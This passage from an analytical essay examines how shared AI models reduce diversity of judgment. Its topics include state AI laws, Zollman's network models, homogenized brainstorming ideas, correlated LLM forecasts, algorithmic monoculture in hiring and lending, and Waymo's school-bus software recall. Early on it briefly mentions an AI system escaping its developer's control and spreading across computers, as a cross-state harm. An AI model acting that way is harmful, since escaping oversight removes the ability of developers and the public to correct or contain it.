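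The size of this cost is uncertain. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions. The concern about small companies also applies much less to frontier laws than to rules for every business that uses AI, because the heaviest duties in frontier laws fall on a few very large developers.

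Fiefia, a Republican, argued the opposite. He said that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on, while a three-year freeze would stop them from responding to new risks, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A single national rule might be better than any state's, but if it isn't, there would be no different state rule to compare it with. Legislators would have to notice the problem by studying the rule itself, and then agree on a change.

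The argument for parallel trials is strongest where states measure results and the effects stay local. It is weaker where companies spend money on 50 sets of paperwork that nobody compares. Congress could come close to Callander and Harstad's remedy by asking states to report the same outcomes and waiting for some results before choosing a national rule. The June draft would have set the national rule before waiting for those results.

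Trahan's floor would still let states test whether a stricter rule prevents more harm, but not whether a looser one would do as well at a lower cost. Companies would still face much of the variation in state rules that they complain about, and somebody would have to decide whether a rule that differs from the federal one is stricter or merely different.

### Harms that cross state borders

We learn little from local trials of a law when the harm it is meant to prevent can occur anywhere. If a model developed in California helps someone attack a hospital's computers in Ohio, the damage is not evidence of how well Ohio's AI law works. The same applies to help with biological weapons, and to an AI system that escapes its developer's control and spreads through computers in many states.

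Suppose developers in one state account for 2 percent of such harm nationwide, and the state passes a law that halves the harm from their models. Its residents are exposed to models from everywhere, so they would face only 1 percent less harm, a change too small to detect. If nearly all developers were in that state, its law could make the whole country much safer, but a comparison with neighboring states would still show no difference. Developers may also apply the strictest state's rule to a model they sell everywhere, which removes the variation between states that an analyst would need.

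Catastrophes may also be rare. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, the chance of ten years without one is about 90 percent with no law and about 95 percent with a law that halves the risk. A decade without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the law worked.

Fiefia would leave such risks to the federal government and let states deal with children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. That division isn't quite so clear, because a fraudster in one state can use AI to deceive a retired person in another. Hiring is easier to study. An employer in Illinois makes decisions about jobs in Illinois, so researchers could compare the people it hires before and after the law with those hired by employers across the border in Indiana over the same period. However, the comparison may show little if a large company uses the same screening model and settings in both states.

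States can learn how to run a safety law even when they can't measure how many disasters it prevents. Once New York's law takes effect, a developer that has a serious incident may have to report it to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. An assessor could compare the two reports to see whether the early one gave officials time to act or mostly contained guesses that the later one corrected.

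## How copying and shared advice reduce variation

When a state copies a law that works, its residents benefit, but the country tests one fewer alternative. The same thing happens when scientists adopt a colleague's method or firms imitate the market leader. A population has to copy its discoveries to benefit from them, but if everyone copies the first decent solution, the search stops before anyone finds out whether a better one exists.

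### Four researchers and a new treatment

Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), uses an example of four medical researchers to illustrate the problem. They know how well the established treatment works, and they put the probability that a new one is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better, so only the two who put it above 50 percent test the new one.

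Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests go slightly against it. Each such result is 40 percent likely if the new treatment is better and 60 percent likely if it is worse, so the chance of two misleading results is 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4). When all four researchers hear both results, the most optimistic one's estimate drops from 66 to 46 percent, and the others' estimates are lower still. They all go back to the old treatment. Further work on it teaches them nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake.

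If the optimist had heard only her own result, her estimate would have fallen to 56 percent. She would have run another test, which might have corrected the error.

Zollman then simulated communities of various sizes, with 10,000 runs for each. Researchers saw only the results of the colleagues they were linked to. Communities where each member heard from two neighbors found the better treatment more often than communities where everyone heard everything, but took much longer. Zollman also tried every possible network of six people. Four of the five most reliable had so few links that removing any link would have split the group in two, while the five fastest had all or nearly all possible links. If only one researcher was still testing the new treatment, a fully linked group was almost three times as likely as the most reliable group to abandon it in the next round.

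Hearing from fewer colleagues helps only on hard problems. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with larger differences. When the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time, a sparse network of six researchers was only about 2 percentage points more likely to succeed than a denser one, and at 53 percent the advantage effectively vanished. Collecting more data in each round also reduced the advantage. Since scientists rarely know how hard their problem is, Rosenstock and colleagues think advising them to communicate less is a mistake.

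They do accept the more general point that a community benefits from keeping different opinions for a while. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that either limited information or strong initial beliefs can maintain this temporary diversity. When both are present, the scientists never agree, so the community doesn't benefit from what its best-informed members have learned.

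### Searching a rugged landscape

David Lazer and Allan Friedman reached a similar result in 2007 for problems with a very large number of possible solutions. Each of their 100 simulated searchers held a string of 20 binary digits. How much a digit added to the solution's quality depended on five other digits, so changing one could undo the benefit of several more. In every round, a searcher copied its contacts' best solution if that was better than its own. Otherwise it changed one digit and kept the change if it helped.

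When all the searchers could see each other, good solutions spread at once and the group improved faster at first. But soon everyone held the same solution, and no single change could improve it. Searchers arranged in a line, who could copy only their neighbors, improved more slowly but ended with a better solution.

In 2012 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported an experiment that contradicted this. In 256 online games, groups of 16 people drilled for imaginary oil on a map. Each player saw what a few others had found, and the links between players formed one of eight networks. The researchers had designed the map to resemble the problems on which slow networks were supposed to win, but groups did better when information spread quickly. Mason and Watts attribute this to the players' choices, since how much people explored depended on the network and on how much they could gain, whereas Lazer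 and Friedman's searchers always followed the same rule.

Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic reproduced both results in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016) by changing how simulated people copy. Slow networks eventually do better when people copy their most successful contact. If they instead copy the most common solution among their contacts, fast networks can do better, probably because a new solution then spreads only after several people have adopted it, which keeps the group from agreeing too early.

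Experiments with data scientists fit this explanation. The competitors in *Impact of network structure on collective learning* switched only to solutions that scored better than their own, and in every trial the groups with slower networks did better, both in their best solution and on average. *Better than Best* finds in simulations that a group can also avoid settling too early if its members copy a random solution that is better than their own instead of always copying the best one.

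*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models groups whose members can work on a problem together as well as copy each other. When they collaborate, one person's approach can get another past the point where she was stuck. Groups that only copied often did worse than people working alone. Groups that mainly collaborated did best when everyone was connected. In the ten-round version of the model, a fully connected group that collaborated for at least one round before it began copying beat a group arranged in a line, both on its best solution and on its average.

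How much sharing reduces variation also depends on the kind of information shared. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave a complex problem to 16-person networks. Where people's contacts were also connected to each other, members collected more varied facts but proposed less varied theories. An organization might therefore let everyone see the same evidence but ask teams to interpret it separately.

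These results suggest that fast communication is more useful when a problem is easy, time is short, or people use what they hear to develop their own ideas. Slower communication is more useful when the problem is hard and people would otherwise all copy whoever is doing best so far.

### An adviser that everyone hears

An AI assistant can have the same effect as copying even if its users never speak to each other. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, whose 1998 model Zollman adapted, studied a similar arrangement. If infinitely many people stand in a line and each sees only their neighbors' results, the population is certain to find the better option, given mild assumptions about their initial beliefs. When Bala and Goyal added a small "royal family" whose results everyone could see, the population could settle on the worse option, because a run of bad luck in the royal family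 could mislead everyone at once.

Unlike the royal family, an assistant such as ChatGPT may know more than any of its users and can give different users different advice. But even an adviser who is better than every user can make the group less accurate. Suppose a hundred analysts estimate a quantity, each with an independent error that is typically about 10. They then consult an assistant whose error is typically only 5, and each forms a new estimate by weighting her own judgment at 60 percent and the assistant's at 40 percent.

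| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of one analyst | 10 | 6.3 |
| Typical spread of the analysts' answers | 10 | 6 |
| Typical error of the group's average | 1 | 2.1 |

Every analyst has good reason to use the assistant, but the average of their answers is now about twice as far from the truth because all hundred contain the assistant's error. The average would be as accurate as before only if the assistant's typical error were 2 or less. The loss matters only if somebody combines the answers. A hundred doctors who each treat their own patients would be better off using the assistant, at least until it made a serious mistake that none of them recognized.

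### Stories, toys and scientific topics

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Another 600 people judged the stories without knowing who had used AI. They rated stories by writers who could get five ideas about 8 percent higher for novelty than stories by people who worked alone, and about 9 percent higher for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might want the story. The least creative writers gained most. But stories by writers who could get one AI idea were about 11 percent more similar to each other than stories by people who worked alone.

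Later experiments on brainstorming found the same loss of variation. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) reanalyzed a set of these experiments. In one task, people had to invent a toy that used a brick and a fan, and nine of those who used ChatGPT independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

Other researchers found that AI ideas did not reduce variety, and in one study increased it. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues asked more than 800 people for new uses for everyday objects after showing them ideas from earlier participants or from ChatGPT. Seeing many AI ideas made the answers more diverse as a group, although individual answers were no more creative. Yun Wan and Yoram Kalman modified Doshi and Hauser's experiment by having the AI write its story ideas as ten characters with different backgrounds and tastes. Stories based on these ideas were as varied as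 stories that people wrote alone.

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, GPT-4 gave many people similar ideas, but Wan and Kalman avoided this loss of variety by making the ideas different, so the loss isn't inevitable. Ordinary users may not do this, because each sees only their own answer and has no reason to notice that it resembles everyone else's. The experiments also lasted minutes and involved small creative tasks, so we can't tell from them how a profession changes after years of using the same assistant.

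Some longer-term evidence comes from a January 2026 *Nature* article in which Qianyue Hao and colleagues analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Yet the range of topics in AI-assisted research was 4.6 percent narrower, and researchers engaged 22 percent less with each other's work. The comparison is observational, so the scientists who adopted AI may have been more productive anyway. Much of the research also used older machine-learning tools that analyze data. These tools work best where data are plentiful, so they can narrow a field by attracting scientists to those topics, without giving anyone advice.

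*The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) argues that AI may first reduce diversity and later increase novelty. If AI leads different fields to describe their work in similar terms, people can combine ideas across those fields more easily. For instance, a team working on Alzheimer's disease might notice that one of its candidate drugs shares a chemical group with a cancer drug. Ghafouri expects this benefit only if people select and rework what the AI gives them and enough variety remains to combine.

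This hypothesis has no data behind it, though it comes with conditions that would refute it, such as novelty falling after AI spreads and never recovering. Doshi and Hauser's results are better evidence that diversity and novelty can move in opposite directions, since readers found the individual stories more novel even as the stories became more alike.

### Three models and a crowd of forecasters

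These experiments can't show whether people are adopting an assistant's mistakes, because stories have no correct answer. Forecasts can show this because they can be checked against what later happens. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions, each with its background description, from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. All the questions had been settled between 2019 and 2025.

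Spiro scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084, and the best model, Claude, scored 0.161. Some models' training data may have included the answers, so he repeated the comparison without the 27 percent of questions on which all three were both right and extremely confident. The crowd then scored 0.100 and Claude 0.212. However, the crowd could follow the news and revise its forecasts, while each model gave a single estimate from the description. The comparison also doesn't cover newer models.

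The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the models amount to one noisy oracle, and puts their effective number at about 1.3. The standard pooling formula gives a slightly lower figure, 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2.

A correlation this high is partly explained by how error is measured. Each error is a forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. When something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction. Even if two people picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75.

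A fairer comparison is with two forecasters who are as accurate as Claude, whose probabilities match how often events happen, and whose forecasts are related only through the outcome. On questions with equal numbers of yes and no answers, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.64 (the Brier score of 0.16 divided by 0.25). Three such forecasters would have an effective number of only 1.3. Spiro is right that averaging the three models helps little, but much of the reason may be that the questions were hard to predict, not that the models share training data or biases.

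Spiro also tested whether the models' biases had passed to people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he compared the crowd's forecast from before that month with its first forecast after February 1, 2023. The crowd had moved toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20, but it had also moved toward the truth, as people normally do when news arrives. After he accounted for that, the crowd had closed an estimated 2.3 percent of its distance from the models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −2.7 to 7.3 percent.

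So he detected no influence, but the test could easily have missed one. If the true effect was as large as his estimate, a study of this size had only a 23 percent chance of detecting it. Metaculus forecasters are also skilled and have reputations to protect, so they are less likely than most people to copy a chatbot. And he tested for influence within a few months of ChatGPT's release, using forecasts from models that weren't released until 2024.

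Spiro also compared the biases of people and models by topic. Before ChatGPT, these had a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Both groups, for example, overestimated the chance of technological events by about 25 percentage points. He infers that the models learned these biases from people, and worries that the models will now confirm those biases. After ChatGPT, the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what he would expect if people were copying the models. But the later period had only 60 questions, including six on health and eight on technology, and chance could easily have produced the change. It is plausible that models repeat our own biases to us, but a correlation across five topic averages is weak evidence for it.

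### Signs that variation is falling

An assessor can use an organization's own records to look for a loss of independent judgment. She can start by giving several employees the same cases and comparing the spread of their estimates with the spread from before they had the assistant. In the example of the hundred analysts, the spread fell from 10 to 6. We would also expect a narrower spread if everyone had become more accurate, so she needs some cases with known outcomes. On these, she should check the error of the group's average as well as each person's error, because the analysts improved individually while their average got worse.

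Faster agreement is another sign. She can measure how long people keep working on alternatives after one option takes the lead, and how much evidence they have collected by the time the last person abandons those alternatives. Quick agreement saves time on an easy question, but if a department used to test three methods for a year and now settles on the assistant's suggestion in a week, it may have stopped testing for the same reason as Zollman's four researchers.

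She should also check whether people hear the advice before they record their own judgment. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, explains the danger with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and announce which color they think is more common. If the first person says red, and the second draws two blue marbles and one red, the second will reason that the first must have seen at least two red ones, and will probably also say red. Those who follow can't tell that the second saw mostly blue. A group of rational people can therefore settle on the wrong color even when their combined draws point to the right one. If they had all written down their draws before anyone announced a color, nobody's information would have been lost.

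Loan officers or doctors can likewise write down an estimate before they see the assistant's. The assessor can then calculate how far each one moved:

weight on the advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A loan officer who first puts the risk of default at 40 percent, sees the assistant's estimate of 60 percent and settles on 55 has moved three-quarters of the way to that estimate, giving the advice a weight of 0.75. If officers give it that much weight even on the kinds of loans where the assistant has often been wrong, their reviews will catch few of its mistakes. Their first estimates also need watching, because if these drift toward the assistant's usual answers over the years, the officers may have learned to predict its advice instead of judging the borrower.

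## Whether markets still correct errors when choosers share a model

Loan officers who defer to an assistant will repeat its mistakes, but their employer pays for the bad loans. A lender that loses money has a reason to change its methods, and better-run rivals can take its customers. It is less clear how well this corrects errors when the rivals use the same assistant. Researchers have studied the question mostly in hiring. They use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers using one algorithm.

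### How a better algorithm can leave every firm worse off

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) describe two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or an algorithm that both can use. The evaluators make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

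Suppose three candidates are worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to whichever firm hires them. Each evaluator ranks them correctly half the time and otherwise puts them in a random order. The algorithm works the same way but is right 53 percent of the time.

If both firms use the algorithm, the first hire is worth $76,500 on average, compared with $75,000 if both use their own evaluators. But the second hire is worth only $50,000, compared with $52,083, because the second firm no longer evaluates the candidates independently. When the first firm has passed over the best candidate by mistake, a separate evaluator ranks her above the other remaining candidate 75 percent of the time. The shared ranking, which produced the mistake, does so only 50 percent of the time.

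| The firm uses | Its rival uses | Expected value of the firm's hire |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | Its own evaluator | $63,542 |
| The algorithm | Its own evaluator | $64,729 |
| Its own evaluator | The algorithm | $63,104 |
| The algorithm | The algorithm | $63,250 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and each ends up with $63,250 instead of $63,542. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver. Unlike the losses from the corn blight, this loss requires no outside shock. Market feedback doesn't correct it, because a firm that went back to its own evaluator alone would do even worse.

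The loss in this example is less than half a percent, and it occurs only if the algorithm is right between about 52.6 and 54.2 percent of the time. A firm whose rival used a less accurate algorithm would prefer its own evaluator, and both firms would gain from sharing a more accurate one. The theorem proves that for evaluators of any given accuracy, some better algorithm has this harmful effect, but not that most better algorithms do.

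The proof assumes that accuracy can vary smoothly up to near-perfect rankings, and that a more accurate ranking gives a better first choice even when some candidates are no longer available. It also needs two less obvious conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each one's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because such a rival leaves better candidates behind. The example meets all these conditions.

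### How large the loss can be

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that if no firm could gain by switching to another ranking on its own, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible choice of rankings. This holds for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings.

To see why, consider the people the firms would hire under the best choice of rankings. If, under the firms' actual choices, earlier firms have taken candidates who account for at least half of this group's total value, the market still has that half, though at different firms. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available when each firm's turn comes, and the firms could get it by switching rankings. Since no firm gains by switching, their current hires must be worth at least that much.

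The loss can come close to half. Suppose only two candidates in a huge pool are any good, and they are almost equally good. One shared algorithm always puts the best candidate first but ranks everyone else at random. Another puts both good candidates somewhere near the top. Every firm may choose the first algorithm for a chance at the best candidate, and then the second-best will almost certainly go unhired.

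Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. They guarantee at least half of the best possible value by assuming that a ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever it places everyone else. If the right order can be only 80 percent as likely as the wrong one, the guarantee falls to 39 percent. With no restriction on the rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. A model that consistently ranks good self-employed applicants below worse salaried ones violates the assumption, so the guarantee doesn't cover some of the most important shared errors.

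### People whom every firm rejects

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studies the harm to applicants instead of firms. Its measure divides the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. If three firms each reject half of the same applicants, independent decisions would lead all three to reject 12.5 percent of them. If all three reject 30 percent, the score is 2.4.

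Training several models on the same data reliably raised the score on three datasets that researchers use to study fairness. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. In tests with an image model and a language model, both much older than today's leading systems, the effect depended on how developers adapted the model. Failures overlapped more when developers added a simple classifier to an unchanged model than when they retrained the model. Two firms that build on the same foundation model therefore don't necessarily reject the same people.

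Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make the strongest defense of shared algorithms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They point out that firms usually have a fixed number of jobs to fill. If the first firm hires the top candidate, the next one hires the runner-up, and so on down the list. A shared ranking therefore leaves about as many people without work as separate rankings do, though different people may miss out.

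They also doubt that sharing an algorithm makes it more likely that a whole social group will be shut out. With 100 candidates for 90 jobs, a shared algorithm leaves all ten members of a group jobless only if it ranks them as the bottom ten. Ninety different algorithms could leave them all jobless without ranking any of them last, because a candidate whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different favorite. The comparison depends on how biased the algorithms are. If every available algorithm ranked some group last, sharing one would guarantee that a group was shut out.

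This defense is more convincing for jobs than for loans. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to lending because creditors have a certain amount of money to lend. But a bank that turns down self-employed applicants can buy government bonds instead, so the total number of borrowers may fall.

Another objection is that a shared algorithm prevents people from improving their prospects. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications, and that separate algorithms favor people who can send more applications. They also consider the opposite concern, that a shared algorithm gives everyone the same target to game. Applicants can game one firm's algorithm too, and a score that averaged many algorithms would be harder to manipulate.

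Some applicants even gain when firms share a model. In a 2024 model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, which Hedden and Raghavan discuss, firms make offers at the same time. If they all use the same ranking, anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can join her favorite. With separate rankings, she may have to settle for a firm she likes less. Kim and colleagues found a similar benefit from sharing in their simulated job market.

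In Peng and Garg's model, firms hire worse candidates when they share a ranking than when they judge independently. If many firms judge independently, nearly everyone they hire is among the best candidates, because a better candidate is more likely to get a very high score from at least one firm. The comparison reverses if very large errors are common enough, because a candidate's highest score is then mostly luck.

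### Combining the algorithms into one

Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms can bring more information to a market, although they note that real algorithms make correlated errors. They simulated markets with 1,000 candidates whose abilities followed a bell curve. A typical estimate of ability was off by half a standard deviation. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one estimate. But firms did best when they all shared the average of the separate estimates, because every decision then used all the information.

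Such an average is an ensemble, a single decision rule built from several models' outputs. It could in principle match or beat separate algorithms, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone would build it. Including the judgment of every firm's hiring manager would mean asking all the managers about each candidate, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. If one firm uses a personality test and another looks at social media, a central developer may not think it worthwhile to collect both kinds of data. An ensemble also needs separate judgments to combine, and firms may stop making their own once they can buy the combined one.

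Hedden and Raghavan expect market forces to limit the damage. If everyone relies on an algorithm that ignores useful information, a firm can profit by collecting that information and hiring the good people its rivals overlook. But the firm first has to suspect that these people are good.

### Why wrong rejections stay hidden

Suppose a lender rejects anyone whose risk of default it estimates to be above 10 percent. Its model estimates this risk at 5 percent for restaurant owners, when it is really 12, and at 12 percent for carpenters, when it is really 5. The lender makes loans to restaurant owners, loses money, and raises its estimate. It makes no loans to carpenters, so it never sees the repayments that would show its estimate is too high, and market feedback can leave that mistake in place forever.

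Other lenders can discover the second mistake if they judge carpenters differently. Suppose each of twenty lenders independently has a 20 percent chance of putting carpenters below the cutoff. The chance that at least one lends to them is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent. If the lenders rely on three independent models, the chance is about 49 percent, and if they all share one, it is 20 percent. A lender that lends to carpenters will make money and grow, and others may copy it.

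This is an example of the exploration problem, which Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most compelling objection to shared algorithms. The problem is a form of the trade-off between exploration and exploitation that James March described. Computer scientists study this trade-off with imaginary slot machines, where a player sees only the payout of the machine she chooses.

In Hedden and Raghavan's version, people arrive one after another and choose between two options with unknown success rates. Everyone starts with the same small sample of results and picks the option with the better record so far. If they all see each other's results, a few unlucky results can make everybody abandon the better option for good, as happened to Zollman's four researchers. If they belong to separate groups that see only their own results, some group is more likely to keep trying the better option. Hedden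 and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, sharing results makes it more likely that the data end up favoring the wrong option. But the proof combines the results of all the groups at the end, and in a real market somebody would have to do that.

Hiring is less vulnerable because firms can't all employ the same person, so they have to try people further down the list. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms with separate initial information still did better than firms that shared one equally good set. Firms that pooled all their information from the start did best. But the simulations assumed that each firm learned how well its rivals' employees had performed, which real firms rarely disclose.

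An algorithm can also explore on purpose by judging candidates by the most favorable plausible estimate. If the lender estimates carpenters' risk at 12 percent, give or take 8, their risk might be as low as 4 percent, so the algorithm would approve some of them to find out. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of a Fortune 500 company's hiring data in which such an algorithm selected a more diverse group than algorithms that picked the candidates with the highest estimates.

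They doubt that users would accept this, because the trials cost money today and the benefits come later. But they note that Google and Netflix already experiment on their users, and that a little randomness in people's choices can produce enough exploration. A poor film recommendation does little harm, though, while a defaulted loan can cost thousands of dollars. A lender that pays for the trial may also find that its rivals copy the result for free.

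### A freight market with AI shippers

The hiring models leave out rising prices, which might drive some buyers away from a crowded choice. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) included rising prices in a simulation with commercial AI models. Fifty shippers each had one load to send every day for 30 days, and 20 trucking companies could carry it. In the main version, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini chose for every shipper. It read each company's price, customer rating, size and specialty, and named three companies in order of preference. The load went to the first of the three with enough room, or wasn't shipped if all three were full.

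On the first day, up to 38 of the 50 shippers put the same carrier first. Models from Anthropic and Google, given the same list, also put that carrier first.

The crowding then eased. In the five main runs, the three most popular carriers' share of first choices fell from 79 percent on the first day to about 42 percent by the end of the month. Random choice would have given them 18 percent. In one run, the favorite's price reached the maximum by day 13, and its share of first choices fell from 74 to about 12 percent. Shippers turned to cheap carriers with few or no reviews. One had a true reliability of 0.90 but a displayed rating of 0.25, based on four reviews. After it had carried 81 loads, its rating was 0.84.

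This change happened mainly because full carriers turned loads away, which forced shippers to try others. Rising prices sped it up. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond only a fifth as strongly, the favorite lost business more slowly but ended with about the same share. The correction was expensive for shippers, as the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 and their net benefit fell by half.

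Dividing the shippers among the three companies' models had no clear effect. The top three carriers' final share was 41 percent, compared with 46 percent across ten runs with GPT alone. That difference could be due to chance, though five mixed runs may be too few to detect a modest benefit. Since the models had the same favorite, mixing them couldn't have done much to prevent the initial crowding. Showing shippers each carrier's remaining capacity worked much better. It cut the top three's share by more than a third, to 29 percent, and doubled the shippers' net benefit because they stopped sending loads to full carriers.

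These results are good evidence that a market can relieve crowding, but weak evidence that it can correct a shared misjudgment of quality. A carrier's reliability affected its reviews but never whether it delivered a load, so a shipper lost nothing by choosing an unreliable one. The newcomers were also in the market from the first day, though without ratings, and no carrier entered or left. All fifty shippers received nearly the same instructions, so real companies would probably crowd together less. But a real carrier might learn what the models prefer and advertise accordingly, which could make crowding worse.

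### Why financial markets may amplify shared errors

A freight shipper who follows the crowd pays more or finds the truck full, but an investor who does so may do well at first, because other people's purchases raise the price of what she has just bought. The rising price then seems to confirm a mistaken forecast instead of correcting it.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model what happens when many investors use AI systems with a common error. If the systems are too pessimistic about a company, their users sell and its share price falls. The company may then have to pay more to borrow, so the forecast partly makes itself true. Developers later train new versions of the systems on data that include the lower price. The strength of this loop is:

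r = φρβ / λ′

Here φ is the share of investors who use AI, ρ is how similar their systems' signals are, β is how strongly a wrong price affects the company's real value, and λ′ is the price impact, meaning how far a given amount of trading moves the price. The loop multiplies extreme losses by 1/(1 − r). If r is 0.25, a loss of 100 causes a further 25, then 6.25, and so on, for a total of about 133. If the signals have nothing in common, or if prices don't affect real values, r is zero and the loop disappears.

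Meng and Chen estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18 to 54 percent larger. These figures are implied by the model, not drawn from observed crashes. The model's conclusion that AI makes markets less able to absorb trades is also hard to follow, because in its equations a given trade moves the price less as more investors use AI, which normally means that the market can absorb more.

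The direct evidence is limited. Meng and Chen compared the quarterly holdings reports of large American investment managers, using a similarity measure on which 1 means identical proportions. The average similarity of two managers' portfolios rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2016–2022, and reached 0.131 during the pandemic in 2020. But they compared time periods, not managers who used AI with managers who didn't, so the growth of index funds or of a few technology companies could also explain the rise.

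Another of their comparisons bears more directly on the mechanism. Among institutions that disclosed using AI, returns differed from one another about as much in stressful quarters as in calm ones. Among other institutions, the variance of these differences was 41 percent higher in stressful quarters. We would expect this if AI users make the same errors in good times and bad, but the data included few crises. Quarterly reports also can't show whether investors sold at the same moment because their systems gave the same signal.

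### When feedback still corrects shared errors

Market feedback is most likely to correct a shared error when the losses fall on whoever makes the choice. A lender that keeps its loans loses money when its model underestimates the risk of lending to restaurant owners. If it sells the loans to investors, it has less reason to question the model. When every lender makes the same mistake, their losses may leave market shares unchanged, so selection between lenders does little to correct it. Each lender still has a reason to look for the cause, as Klarna did when its customer service got worse.

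Somebody must also try the options that the model rejects. Shippers had to do this when trucks were full, and employers with vacancies may have to as well, but a lender can just make fewer loans. An assessor should therefore find out how many applicants below the cutoff got a loan anyway, and whether they repaid it. If 200 carpenters below the cutoff got loans, we would expect about 24 defaults if the model's estimate is right and about 10 if their true risk is 5 percent. That difference is large enough to notice if somebody keeps records of such loans.

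Finally, prices have to make the crowded choice less attractive. If twenty lenders compete for the same approved customers, the interest they can charge falls, and lending to carpenters becomes relatively more profitable. A legal limit on interest rates could weaken this incentive if it stops lenders from charging enough to cover the risk of a trial. Even without such a limit, a lender that puts carpenters' risk at 12 percent has no reason to expect a profit from them. It needs information that the shared model lacks, such as its own repayment records or a branch manager's knowledge of the carpenters in her town.

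## Whether one operator's fleet can correct errors instead

A single lender rarely lends to enough unlikely borrowers to find out that its model is wrong about them. The company that runs the model for twelve lenders could collect repayment records from all twelve. In fleet learning, the operator of a centrally run system likewise collects failures from every unit and sends one correction to all of them. If this works well enough, a population of identical systems might correct its mistakes faster than a varied one, and losing variation would matter less. Driverless taxis are a good test because American regulators publish the faults that companies report to them.

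### From one logged failure to a repaired fleet

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. American drivers must wait while a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety.

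Fleet learning starts with a log of what each car's sensors detect and what the car does. Somebody then has to notice that a recorded event was a failure. On September 22, Waymo's monitoring flagged a car that had slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then driven on while the stop arm was still out. The car hit nobody and the police issued no citation, so a company that logged only crashes would have missed the failure.

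Waymo's engineers saw that such events were becoming more common, and in October they traced them to an August 20 software release that had changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstacle to the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

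The fix gave priority to waiting for the bus. Waymo tested it, then released it in stages between November 5 and 17. A staged release lets engineers stop if the first cars to get the update do worse. If an update goes wrong, the last resort is to restore the previous version, which the operator must have kept.

Waymo updated its last car 56 days after the first known event, and its cars received 12 citations for the fault in that time. American seed companies had taken two winters to replace the corn crop.

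### One large fleet or a hundred small ones

Suppose a fault causes one failure per million miles. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would have a failure about every four days. (Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week in late 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).) If a hundred separate operators each drove a million miles a year, each would average one failure a year, and 37 percent of them would have none in a given year. An engineer who needs three similar cases to recognize a pattern would wait about eleven days at the large operator and three years at a small one.

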